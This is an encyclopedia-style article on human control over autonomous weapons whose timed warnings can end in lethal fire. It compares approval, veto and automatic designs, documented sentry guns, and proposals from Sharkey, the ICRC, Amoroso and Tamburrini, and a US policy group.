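# Human control over timed escalation to lethal action in autonomous weapon systems

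## How a timed warning can lead to automatic fire

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on such weapons, uses roughly this definition and gives the sentry gun as an example. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most existing systems that can work this way are defensive. They protect ships, vehicles, bases or borders. A few of those that guard against people can also broadcast a warning before firing.

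In timed escalation, a weapon system gives a warning, waits a set time and takes a more forceful step if preset conditions are met. The last step may be gunfire. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and roboticists disagree about whether such a sequence should ever be allowed to end in lethal fire without a human's approval. Much of their argument concerns meaningful human control, a standard with several competing definitions. All require people to keep real, not just nominal, control over the use of force.

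### One sequence at a fence

Imagine a gun turret on a tower behind a border fence, at night. A thermal camera picks up a warm, moving shape 400 meters out, and the software classifies it as a person. A loudspeaker orders the person to stop and raise both hands. The system waits 20 seconds. The shape keeps coming, so the loudspeaker gives a second warning, this time that the guards will shoot, and ten more seconds pass. The turret still does not fire. It sends a proposal to fire to an operator in a command post, with the picture, the range and a clock that counts down from 15. (All these times are illustrative.)

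Those 15 seconds are the decision window, the time a person has to act between the system's proposal to fire and the moment when the gun fires or holds fire.

The operator can answer yes, answer no, or not answer. Operators may not answer because they are watching another screen, the link is down, or 15 seconds is too short to make out what the picture shows. Somebody has to choose the default on silence in advance, which is what the system does if no person has answered when the decision window ends. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention an example from another kind of weapon, Israel's Trophy, which protects vehicles against incoming projectiles. Published details suggest that a Trophy on an unmanned vehicle shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

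The system's firing conditions are what must be true before it may move from one step to the next. Four of them come up often in the debate.

- Compliance: the person has not obeyed, since anyone who stops, turns back or surrenders should bring the sequence to an end.
- Protected persons: nothing indicates that the target is someone whom nobody may lawfully attack, such as a civilian, a medic, or a fighter who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.
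- Confidence: the confidence score, the number that a recognition system attaches to its own classification, is above a set threshold, though a score of 0.9 need not mean that the system is right nine times in ten.
- Override: no operator has used the override, the power to halt or reverse the sequence at any step.

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) described a similar scene in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office. In it, future robot sentries would challenge visitors ("Who goes there?"), ask for identification, and carry weapons able to disable or kill an intruder who refused to stop. They asked under what conditions anyone would authorize such force. In a passage on armed ground vehicles, they also asked whether a supervising soldier could override a decision to fire, and how much time that would take.

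Parts of the sequence already existed as hardware. Boston University's *Sentry gun sees computes and shoots* describes a prototype that gave spoken warnings and delayed before firing to guard against mistaken shots. The inventors' next version would send the gun's video and its analysis of the possible threat to a remote operator, who would make the final decision.

### Approval, veto and automatic designs

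In an approval design, usually called human in the loop, the system does not fire until a person approves. In a veto design, a form of human on the loop, the system fires when the decision window ends unless a person stops it. In an automatic design, usually called human out of the loop, the system fires when its own conditions are met, and no person can step in.

| Design | Usual name | If nobody answers | Level on the Sheridan–Verplank scale |
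|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Human in the loop | The gun holds | 5 |
| Veto | A form of human on the loop | The gun fires | 6 |
| Automatic | Human out of the loop | The gun fires; nobody had a chance to answer | 7 to 10 |

The turret at the fence could be any of these designs, depending on what it does by default if the operator doesn't respond and how long the operator has to respond (the window). If the default is to hold fire, the turret is an approval design whatever the length of the window, because an unanswered proposal lapses. Changing the default to fire makes it a veto design, even if its cameras, loudspeaker and operator's screen stay the same. Cutting the window to zero then makes it automatic. The change from veto to automatic is gradual, because a turret with a half-second window is still a veto design on paper, but no operator could use the veto in that time.

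The phrase "human on the loop" obscures some of this, because people also use it for systems that, unlike a veto design, give the operator no notice of a shot and no window in which to stop it. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, applies it to a gun that selects and engages targets by itself while a nearby operator can turn it off, either remotely (a "soft kill") or with a switch on the gun (a "hard kill"). Velez-Green argues in favor of such guns but concedes that both methods might fail to save the first people the gun wrongly engages, because the operator would probably not see the mistake coming.

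*Warfare* raises the same difficulty with a sentry gun that a commander can turn on and off. It concludes that the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the active gun selects and engages targets on its own, and a human is much less able to monitor and react than the machine. The entry treats the line between on the loop and out of the loop as a matter of degree, which seems right. What a person can do about a particular shot depends on how long they have to respond and what the weapon does if they don't.

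An approval design has its own weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An operator who approves every proposal does little more than delay the sequence.

### Where the designs fall on the ten levels

The veto design is older than the dispute about autonomous weapons and comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate these vehicles remotely, especially their manipulators and sensors. They set out ten levels, from full human control to full computer control. Most later writers quote the levels as worded by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000).

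At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts automatically. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told afterwards. The computer always reports to the person at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

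The differences between levels 7 to 10 don't matter to the person at the fence. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, even though it looks like only one small step out of nine, because an unanswered proposal then counts as approval rather than refusal.

The scale also doesn't account for the kind of action being taken. Sheridan and Verplank had in mind tasks such as underwater search and the recovery of objects. A mechanical arm that closes on the wrong object can usually open again, so a restricted time to veto may be a sensible way to save the operator's attention, but a shot cannot be undone. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and critic of autonomous weapons, later drew up a separate five-level scale for weapons.

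In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman objects more broadly that a one-dimensional scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He calls the ten levels "mind-limiting" for this reason and proposes separate axes for automation and control, with the aim of getting a high value on both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had refined the scale in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own degree of automation. A sentry gun may therefore keep watch fully automatically while a person makes every decision to shoot. The known sentry guns mostly work this way, or at least their makers say they do.

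### The three known sentry guns

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of robotic sentry weapon: the Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli firm Rafael, and two South Korean models, Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II. Development of all three finished between 2006 and 2010. They use daylight and infrared cameras and recognize targets mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name, given how armies use them.

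The Super aEgis II comes closest to the sequence at the fence. According to its maker, DODAAM, it can detect a human-sized target at 3 kilometers by day and 2.2 kilometers at night. DODAAM originally intended it to carry out every step by itself, and gave it a speech interface for questioning and warning the people it detected. Prospective buyers asked for safeguards, reportedly because they feared that the gun would make mistakes.

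DODAAM then revised the system to offer three modes. In the first, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire, then manually give the input to shoot. In the second, the operator supervises the system and can override it. In the third, the system runs without real-time human supervision. According to DODAAM, all its users had chosen the first mode. The gun reportedly protects air bases and some critical infrastructure in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

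This is the best-documented case of a sentry gun moving from automatic fire to human approval. Buyers asked for the change, and on this account no law or treaty required it. The evidence is limited, however. Boulanin and Verbruggen's account of the gun relies largely on one BBC article from 2015, and the statement about users' settings comes from the gun's maker.

Customers asked for the Super aEgis II's safety features, and they can also ask to have them removed. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site and not the strongest source, reports that DODAAM can modify most of these features at a customer's request, so that software-controlled machine-gun fire follows automatic detection. It adds that outsiders do not seem to know whether a Super aEgis II has ever fired on people in automatic mode. Most of the "intruders" that its operators see are apparently four-legged animals.

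The password therefore guards against an accident or a single careless operator, but not against an army that decides to remove human control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons for the Defense Department, made the general point in an interview with CBS. According to Slashdot's *Are We Headed to a Future With Autonomous Robot Soldiers?*, he said that with technology already on the market, "a few lines of code" are enough to remove the human.

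#### Sentry Tech

Early press reports of the Israeli gun show how easily descriptions of these weapons can confuse one design with another. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) opens by describing an automatic design, in which sensors "would shoot anything" entering a 60-kilometer stretch of the Gaza border. Two sentences later it describes an approval design, in which the sensors detect something and a remote operator can then authorize its destruction.

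The other accounts support the explanation. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes observers in a command center activating machine guns on towers along the fence. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the system reportedly can only alert an operator, who takes control, speaks to the person through the gun's audio equipment, gives the warning, and decides whether to fire based on the response. In that account, a human gives even the warning, and there is no automatic timer. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* also says that a human must activate and fire the gun, but adds "for now".

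#### The SGR-A1

Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the South Korean army, can fire autonomously. Lin and colleagues state, without citing a source, that a soldier can fire the gun manually or the robot can fire it in "fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". Velez-Green collects further reports of such a mode from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the *International Review of the Red Cross* and several large news organizations, and regards them as reliable. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, said that a human and not the robot "should" make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could make it.

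Samsung Techwin has denied this more than once. In 2007 it insisted that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a spokesperson, Huh Kwang-hak, said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". In TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*, the company still said that a human in a remote bunker must make the decision to fire, but the article also cites experts who suggested that an operator could hack the robot to get round this. Human Rights Watch (2012), although it campaigns against autonomous weapons, likewise described a gun that fires "if a human grants the command". Boulanin and Verbruggen also report that the gun only alerts an operator, and that each gun needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

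The evidence that the SGR-A1 has an automatic mode is weaker than the number of reports suggests, because many of them may come from one source. Yoo's "should" could just as naturally come from an engineer explaining why the gun has no such mode. Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an automatic mode even if it existed, because of the bad press that would follow. That would explain a false denial, but a company telling the truth would issue the same denial. The gun may have an automatic mode, but this is unproven, and Velez-Green accepts that the question is open. Photographs of the gun cannot settle it, because the difference may lie in software.

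The sources also differ on whether the gun or its operator speaks to the intruder. Velez-Green writes that the gun can issue verbal warnings and recognize surrender, for instance when someone drops a weapon and raises their hands. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes an attempt to identify the person through voice recognition and an access code. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the human operator issues the warning, as with the Sentry Tech, but they also mention that the gun can reportedly recognize raised arms. None of these accounts gives a waiting time.

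Several sources agree that the SGR-A1 treats any person in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip between North and South Korea, as an enemy. The gun relies on the person's location instead of testing whether they are a protected person, so this presumption is only as good as the claim that no civilians go there. Velez-Green defends it for the zone, which is heavily fortified and has no civilians in it, but says that the same gun would do more harm than good on the U.S.-Mexico border.

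It is unclear whether the gun was ever placed in the zone. Velez-Green cites reports of a test there in 2010 and of several units in operation. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone and that South Korea never deployed the gun there. They also say that South Korea tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that it was out of service by 2017.

### Guns that aim at drones

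At least one maker has designed a sentry gun to fire automatically at people, but nobody has publicly confirmed that such a gun has done so. Automatic fire at objects is routine. Lin and colleagues describe how the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles, searches, tracks, evaluates the threat, fires and checks the result without a human command. The Navy uses this full automatic mode only as a last line of defense. Land-based air defenses such as the Patriot missile system also have automatic modes. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that armed forces run such systems under human supervision and intend them to fire by themselves only when people have too little time to respond.

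Small, cheap drones have since brought the same problem to ordinary army units, and by 2026 armies were turning to machine-gun turrets that aim automatically. One of these, Bullfrog, from the Texas company Allen Control Systems, uses software to find a drone, track it and keep the gun pointed at it. The company has described the human's part as giving permission to fire, which makes Bullfrog an approval design. It has also said that the turret could work without that permission if the military wanted it to. Much like the Super aEgis II, Bullfrog therefore makes human approval a setting that the customer chooses. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, would also apply to that choice. The company's statements do not show which setting any particular turret in service uses.

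Unlike a person at a fence, a drone gets no warning or chance to surrender, so the compliance condition doesn't apply. The only protected persons to consider are those who might be standing where the bullets and debris come down, a worry that Lin and colleagues already had about the land version of Phalanx near civilian buildings. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its last 300 meters in about 11 seconds, and if several come at once, the operator has to divide those seconds among them. This gives an army a strong reason to change the default so that the system fires, rather than holds, when the operator doesn't respond. The reason is much weaker at a fence, where the target is on foot and the system has already spent half a minute on warnings.

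## The case for requiring human approval of every lethal shot

Opponents of the countdown hold that a person must decide on each lethal shot before it happens, and that a chance to object does not count as deciding. Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, bases this view on how people think under pressure. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he sorts weapons into five levels by what the human does before an attack. The levels draw on the same kind of research as Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, but Sharkey also judges each level.

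| Level | What happens before an attack | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about the target | The ideal |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve (approval design) | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto (veto design) | Unacceptable |
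| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks with no human involved (automatic design) | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rest on a distinction that Daniel Kahneman popularized in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, between the fast, automatic reasoning people use to ride a bicycle and the slow, deliberate reasoning they use to make a diplomatic decision. Stress or hurry easily disrupts slow reasoning, and fast reasoning then takes over. Sharkey lists four habits of fast reasoning that are dangerous in someone supervising a weapon. People reasoning this way settle on one reading of an ambiguous scene and drop their doubts. They invent intentions, and so may mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. They accept suggestions, including a computer's. They also ignore whatever is out of view, so a man firing a rifle looks hostile if they haven't seen the wolf that is after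 his goats.

Sharkey gives three reasons for rejecting level 4. A veto does not encourage the operator to check the target. The short time allowed reinforces automation bias and leaves no time for doubt. And because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, the design undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. The first two reasons are connected, since the operator can accept the machine's target by doing nothing but must find a reason to reject it and act on that reason before time runs out.

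Sharkey cites the US Army's Patriot missile system as an example of the errors that occur when people have little time to veto an attack. During the Iraq war in 2003 (Sharkey says 2004), Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. When the Pentagon said that humans could veto the proposals of a new aiming system for armored vehicles, Sharkey told Army Technology that the word "veto" "raises alarm bells". Sharkey said that humans do not have meaningful control if the robot chooses the target and they can only veto its choice.

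### Who carries the burden of doubt

Sharkey makes the point about presumptions in a single sentence, but it is the most distinctive of the three and the hardest to answer with better software or training.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian to presume that they are. The attacker therefore has to justify firing, and the person targeted doesn't have to prove they are a civilian. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the attacker must judge whether there are enough indicators to justify the attack. Slight doubt does not always rule out firing.

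Now take the operator of the turret at the fence, with 15 seconds on the clock.

| The operator's state when time runs out | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| Sure that the target is lawful | The gun fires | The gun fires |
| Sure that the target is not lawful | The gun holds | The gun holds |
| Unsure, or has not answered | The gun holds | The gun fires |

If operators act on what they believe, the approval and veto designs differ only in the last row, which includes the case the presumption is meant for. An operator in doubt would withhold approval, so the person at the fence would not be shot, whereas a system with a veto would shoot that person unless the operator came up with a reason to spare them within 15 seconds.

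Suppose the turret proposes 100 targets. The operator is sure that 60 are lawful and 10 are unlawful, and is undecided or silent on the other 30. The gun fires 60 times if the operator must approve each shot, and 90 times if it fires unless the operator vetoes. If 12 of the 30 uncertain targets are civilians and the rest are attackers, the veto design fires on 12 civilians whom the approval design would have spared, while the approval design lets 18 attackers come closer. Supporters of the countdown will object to the danger from those 18, but under the presumption an army has to accept that risk until somebody has resolved the doubt.

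An army could try to fix the veto design by ordering operators to stop the gun whenever they are unsure. This would help only when operators notice their doubt, and if Sharkey is right about fast reasoning, hurried operators often won't feel any. It also wouldn't help when the link is dead or the operator is too slow.

A better reply is that the machine has already met the burden, because it proposes a shot only after its firing conditions are true. Silence then leaves that judgment in place. The ICRC denies that a machine can make this judgment, and gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. If the thief wants to help the enemy, the theft may count as taking part in hostilities, in which case soldiers are allowed to attack the thief while it lasts. They are not allowed to attack a thief who only wants to make money. The two thefts could look identical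 to a sensor, and the ICRC holds that nobody can reduce such assessments to numbers in a target profile. The reversal argument depends on this premise, because someone who thinks software can lawfully settle who is a civilian has no reason to see a reversal.

### Five conditions for meaningful control

Sharkey concludes with five conditions that he considers necessary for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should have:

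1. full awareness of the context and the situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. the ability to notice and react to changes since the planning of the attack, such as a change in whether the target is legitimate;
3. active mental participation in the attack;
4. enough time to deliberate about the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely;
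5. a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack.

A veto design meets the fifth condition, at least in principle, because it gives the operator a means to abort. It does not guarantee the third, since the gun can kill someone while the operator is looking at another screen. The countdown makes the fourth especially hard to meet, because the operator has only fifteen seconds to work out who the person is, whether shooting them is necessary and who else might get hit.

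The timer causes only part of the trouble with the first two. Even someone who could study a thermal image of one warm shape for an hour would learn little about the surroundings. But the timer does matter if the person raises their hands at second 14, because the operator then has one second to see it and press the button. An army could give the operator more time by showing the scene from the first spoken warning, which would add half a minute at the fence, but this still wouldn't require anyone to take part in the decision.

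The first condition is very demanding. Artillery crews often cannot see what they are shelling, and few commanders have ever had "full" awareness. If Sharkey's list were treated as a strict minimum, many weapons that nobody calls autonomous would fail it. The list is more useful for comparing designs, and the veto design still compares badly.

### Why a "yes" is not enough

Replacing the veto button with an approval button would mean that an operator's doubt prevents the shot, as the law requires. Sharkey also rejects this arrangement, his level 3, because of automation bias, which M. L. Cummings found in an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles. Even level 2, in which the operator chooses from a list of targets, is risky if the software ranks them, because a hurried operator will tend to choose the one at the top.

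Sharkey's requirement is therefore stricter than approval. He told Army Technology that the human must "deliberate on potential targets to determine their legitimacy for every attack". The Sentry Tech operator, who reportedly questions the person before deciding whether to fire, comes close to level 1. An operator who is shown a picture with a box drawn around a figure and asked to confirm is also in the loop, but at level 3.

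In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, likewise argues that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement and tempts officials to merely add a person to the process. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard, but would let it establish that control by various means and at different stages of a system's development and use. This is looser than Sharkey's demand for deliberation before each attack. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026), the youth branch of a campaign for a treaty, also warns that automation bias and time pressure undermine accountable decisions even where human oversight "is nominally present".

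Sharkey calls both level 3 and level 4 "unacceptable", but they are not equally dangerous. An operator who trusts the machine too much will make the same mistakes at both. But if the operator is undecided, distracted or cut off, only the level 4 gun fires, so level 3 is a good deal safer for the person at the fence, even if it is not good enough.

### Dignity and accountability

The arguments so far concern mistakes, so a more accurate machine would weaken them. But many opponents think that even a perfectly accurate machine should not decide to kill. The Stop Killer Robots campaign objects on its *About Us* page to technology that reduces people to "stereotypes, labels or just a pattern of 1's and 0's". According to Al-Monitor (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it "morally repugnant" for machines to select a target and take a life without human control and judgment. On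 this view, killing is so grave that somebody should have to consider the particular person who is about to die, and a sensor that matches a shape to a profile does not do that.

People who hold this view tend to refuse to negotiate over acceptable error rates. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a first-person ICRC blog essay, argues that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are really deciding, and calls the matter a moral line.

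Artillery is also a problem for the dignity argument. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it, and few people call that a special affront to dignity. The best answer is a distinction the ICRC draws for legal purposes. The user of most weapons chooses a specific target, time and place, while the user of an autonomous weapon switches it on and likely won't know who or what will set it off. This answer works well against an automatic gun but less well against a veto design with an attentive operator, who can see the particular person on the screen and knows when the shot will come. If that operator chooses to let the clock run down, a human being has considered the target. But a veto design also allows the weapon to fire when nobody is watching, and the dignity argument has most force in that case.

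The accountability argument starts from a principle governments accepted in 2019, when the UN expert group on these weapons affirmed that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*). Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the same group that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

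If the turret kills a shepherd under an approval design, one person approved the shot and can be asked why. Under a veto design, the operator did nothing and can say that 15 seconds was too short. The commander can say that the operator had a button to stop it, and the manufacturer can say that the gun worked as specified. Each has a point, but the blame may fall on the operator, who had the least power to prevent the death.

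The law still assigns some responsibility. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain accountable for it. A commander who set the default to fire would have to answer for that policy, but it may have been set months earlier, and nobody would have judged whether to shoot this shepherd. Requiring approval doesn't fully solve the problem, because an operator who approves every proposal without scrutiny is a convenient person to blame.

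### What the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots propose

The ICRC would regulate autonomous weapons mainly by type of target. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the UN talks on these weapons, proposes a treaty ban on those "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. All others could be used only against "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The draft that governments were discussing contained neither rule, though the ICRC supported that draft as a basis for negotiation.

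The ban would apparently cover a turret whose operator can only veto a shot, because the ICRC uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes ships' defensive guns whose operators can cancel an attack. A turret that cannot fire until someone approves the shot falls outside that definition. Where the target is a person, the ICRC's position thus requires the operator's approval rather than just a chance to veto, while Sharkey's requires the operator to choose the target rather than merely approve it.

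The ICRC's main reason is that a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by being wounded or surrendering, and the user who switched on the weapon earlier cannot foresee it. Most military equipment doesn't change status this way. A warship, for example, will still be a warship when the missile arrives. The ICRC also cites the precedent of landmines, which it regards as crude autonomous weapons. Governments first tried to restrict them, in 1980 and 1996, but most then concluded that restrictions were not enough and in 1997 banned the mines that a person sets off. Mines aimed at vehicles remain legal.

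Attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. According to the ICRC's paper, this may require them to use another weapon or method that lets a human intervene before the strike, if one is feasible. Changing one setting would make the turret at the fence wait for human approval before firing. An army that instead let it fire unless a human vetoed the shot would have to explain why waiting for approval was not feasible against someone on foot.

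Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, agrees with the ICRC that governments must prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published in August, that governments must adopt this ban and write rules on meaningful human control for all other autonomous weapons. The campaign worries that governments now discuss only compliance with existing law and neglect the broader case for control. It also gives its own reason for the ban in *Box IV* (2026), a statement from March, arguing that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, so weapons aimed at people would reproduce racism and other prejudices with lethal results.

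Neither organization has softened its position since. On November 23, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks in Geneva had ended without a mandate for a treaty. The next day, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

### The missile-defense objection

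If a human must deliberate before every attack, navies will have to switch off the automatic mode of guns such as Phalanx, which they have long accepted as a last defense against missiles. A missile flying at 300 meters a second covers its last 3 kilometers in ten seconds. Several may arrive together, and a crew that deliberates about each one may be killed before it finishes. Sharkey's guidelines make no exception for this and classify level 5 as unacceptable whatever the target.

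Most supporters of this view reply by narrowing the rule. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". A missile is a military objective by nature, and the ICRC notes that existing defenses generally operate where there are no civilians, often under a human who can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* likewise observes that past autonomous weapons were limited in type, duration, area and setting. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, who also build on Sharkey's levels, keep a strict rule as the default but allow agreed exceptions.

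This answers the objection, but it narrows the requirement from every lethal shot to every shot aimed at a person. That makes no difference for the fence. For other targets the result is odd, because tanks and fighter jets are military objectives by nature and have people inside them. Under the ICRC's proposal, a weapon could destroy a tank and its crew without anyone's approval, but could not fire at a soldier walking beside it. The argument from changing status can explain this difference, since a tank is much easier to classify than a person, but the argument from dignity cannot, because the crew would be killed on the basis of sensor data just as the soldier would.

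The Patriot shootings pose a problem for the narrower rule. Both aircraft shot down were friendly, but they were military aircraft, which are military objectives by nature when they belong to the enemy. The operators had a chance to intervene. A ban on weapons that target people would not have saved the three airmen.

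## The case for letting a supervised countdown run out

People who would let a weapon fire at the end of an unanswered countdown hold one of two views. The limited-veto view is that the power to stop a weapon gives people enough control in a few settings, mainly defense against incoming shells and rockets. The advance-judgment view is that a commander can make the judgment beforehand by limiting where, when and at what the weapon may fire.

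If no operator is present, the limited-veto view implies that the weapon should be off, because nobody is controlling it. On the advance-judgment view, the operator's absence may not matter, because the person who switched the weapon on decided at that point to use force.

### A veto only where an agreed rule allows it

The most detailed version of the limited-veto view is in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report that Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote for the committee Sharkey chairs. They begin with the purposes of human control, which are to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to leave somebody whom a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives. They argue that how much control this takes depends on the weapon and its use, so a single rule for every weapon will be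 too loose for some and too strict for others.

They therefore propose if-then rules that require a minimum level of human control depending on a weapon's mission, location and manner of operation.

- Mission: whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether commanders already know the targets or the weapon looks for them, and whether the targets are people, contain people or are unoccupied.
- Place: whether civilians or friendly troops are present, whether the enemy has autonomous systems there, and how quickly the scene changes.
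- Manner of operation: whether the weapon loiters in search of targets, learns its own decision rules or works in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

The "then" part sets one of five levels, adapted from Sharkey's.

| If the weapon's task is | Then a human must at least |
|---|---|
| Anything that no agreed exception covers | Choose the target (levels 1 and 2) |
| Attacking military targets that commanders have mapped in advance | Approve the attack (level 3) |
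| Attacking people, or vehicles with people inside, in places without civilians, such as some deserts | Approve the attack (level 3) |
| Shielding occupied sites or vehicles from shells and rockets | Supervise, with the power to abort (level 4) |

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a high level of human control as the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement, so an army could not exempt its own weapon. They rule out level 5, at which no human is involved after activation, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a human effectively chooses the target. They concede that major powers, including the United States, oppose such a treaty.

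Amoroso and Tamburrini's level 4 also differs from Sharkey's, which gives a human a limited time to veto an attack before it happens. In their version, a program selects and engages targets while a human watches and can abort, but the human need not be notified of a particular shot or given time to veto it. They would therefore allow looser human control against rockets than a countdown provides.

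The turret at the fence does not qualify for level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry gun at level 3, because somebody has to check whether the person in its sights is hors de combat. A commander might argue that the turret belongs at level 4 because it defends an occupied base, and some of their wording, about "defending human-occupied sites or vehicles", would support this. But their examples for that level are the Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming munitions. The best-developed scheme for letting a weapon fire unless a human vetoes it therefore excludes human targets. A treaty based on it would need to specify defense "against munitions", since almost every sentry gun defends an occupied site.

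### Five seconds before the weapon fires

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed a much simpler rule in April 2026. It wants Congress to require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made this necessary, but would have to notify Congress, much as the government already does for covert action. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that cannot work with any delay.

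In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik gives examples of the excluded systems. Trophy and Iron Fist take milliseconds to destroy rockets and missiles aimed at a vehicle, and other systems intercept artillery and mortar shells within seconds of detecting them. The rule would cover lethal decisions about people, or about "platforms" such as ships and vehicles, when time is not critical. Commanders could always require a longer window. The five-second figure rests mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars.

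It is unclear whether the proposal requires human approval or only a chance to veto. Its name, "Human in the Loop Delay Minima", suggests approval. ARI also says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, and describes a semi-autonomous system as one that stops and waits for a human to approve. But the rule itself requires only a five-second delay between the machine's recommendation and the attack. ARI says this delay preserves "some possibility of intervention", which is what a veto provides.

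Consider how the rule would apply to three turrets:

- A turret that fires after 15 seconds unless somebody stops it would comply.
- A turret that waits for approval and fires as soon as the operator gives it, two seconds after the recommendation, would break the rule, even though a human said yes.
- A turret that counts to five and fires while the operator is out of the room would apparently comply too, unless Congress defined a "human decision window" as one with a human present.

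The proposal regulates speed but leaves open what happens when no one answers a recommendation. To make it require human approval, Congress would have to add that an unanswered recommendation lapses.

A delay suits the problem Viteznik describes. A naval officer in the South China Sea sees a recommendation to strike a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94 percent. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6 percent might contain, and she approves. This officer is already in the loop, and a few more seconds might help her think. ARI believes that current Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, is too vague to prevent such empty approvals.

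The same five seconds would do little to restrain a turret set to fire if its operator does not respond. An army could cut the countdown at the fence from 15 seconds to five and still obey the law. The rule also applies mainly when time is not critical, which is when an army could most easily wait for an answer. ARI calls five seconds a minimum that does not guarantee meaningful oversight. It is also skeptical of the veto, arguing that supervision under pressure turns into rubber-stamping, so its failure to address an operator's silence is even more surprising.

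Viteznik also considers the opposite objection, that even five seconds is too long if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. She replies that the Aegis and Patriot air-defense systems already give their supervisors only a few seconds, and that American forces routinely operate with delayed data. If so, the rule would put those forces at little disadvantage, though it might not change much in practice.

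### The Dutch "wider loop"

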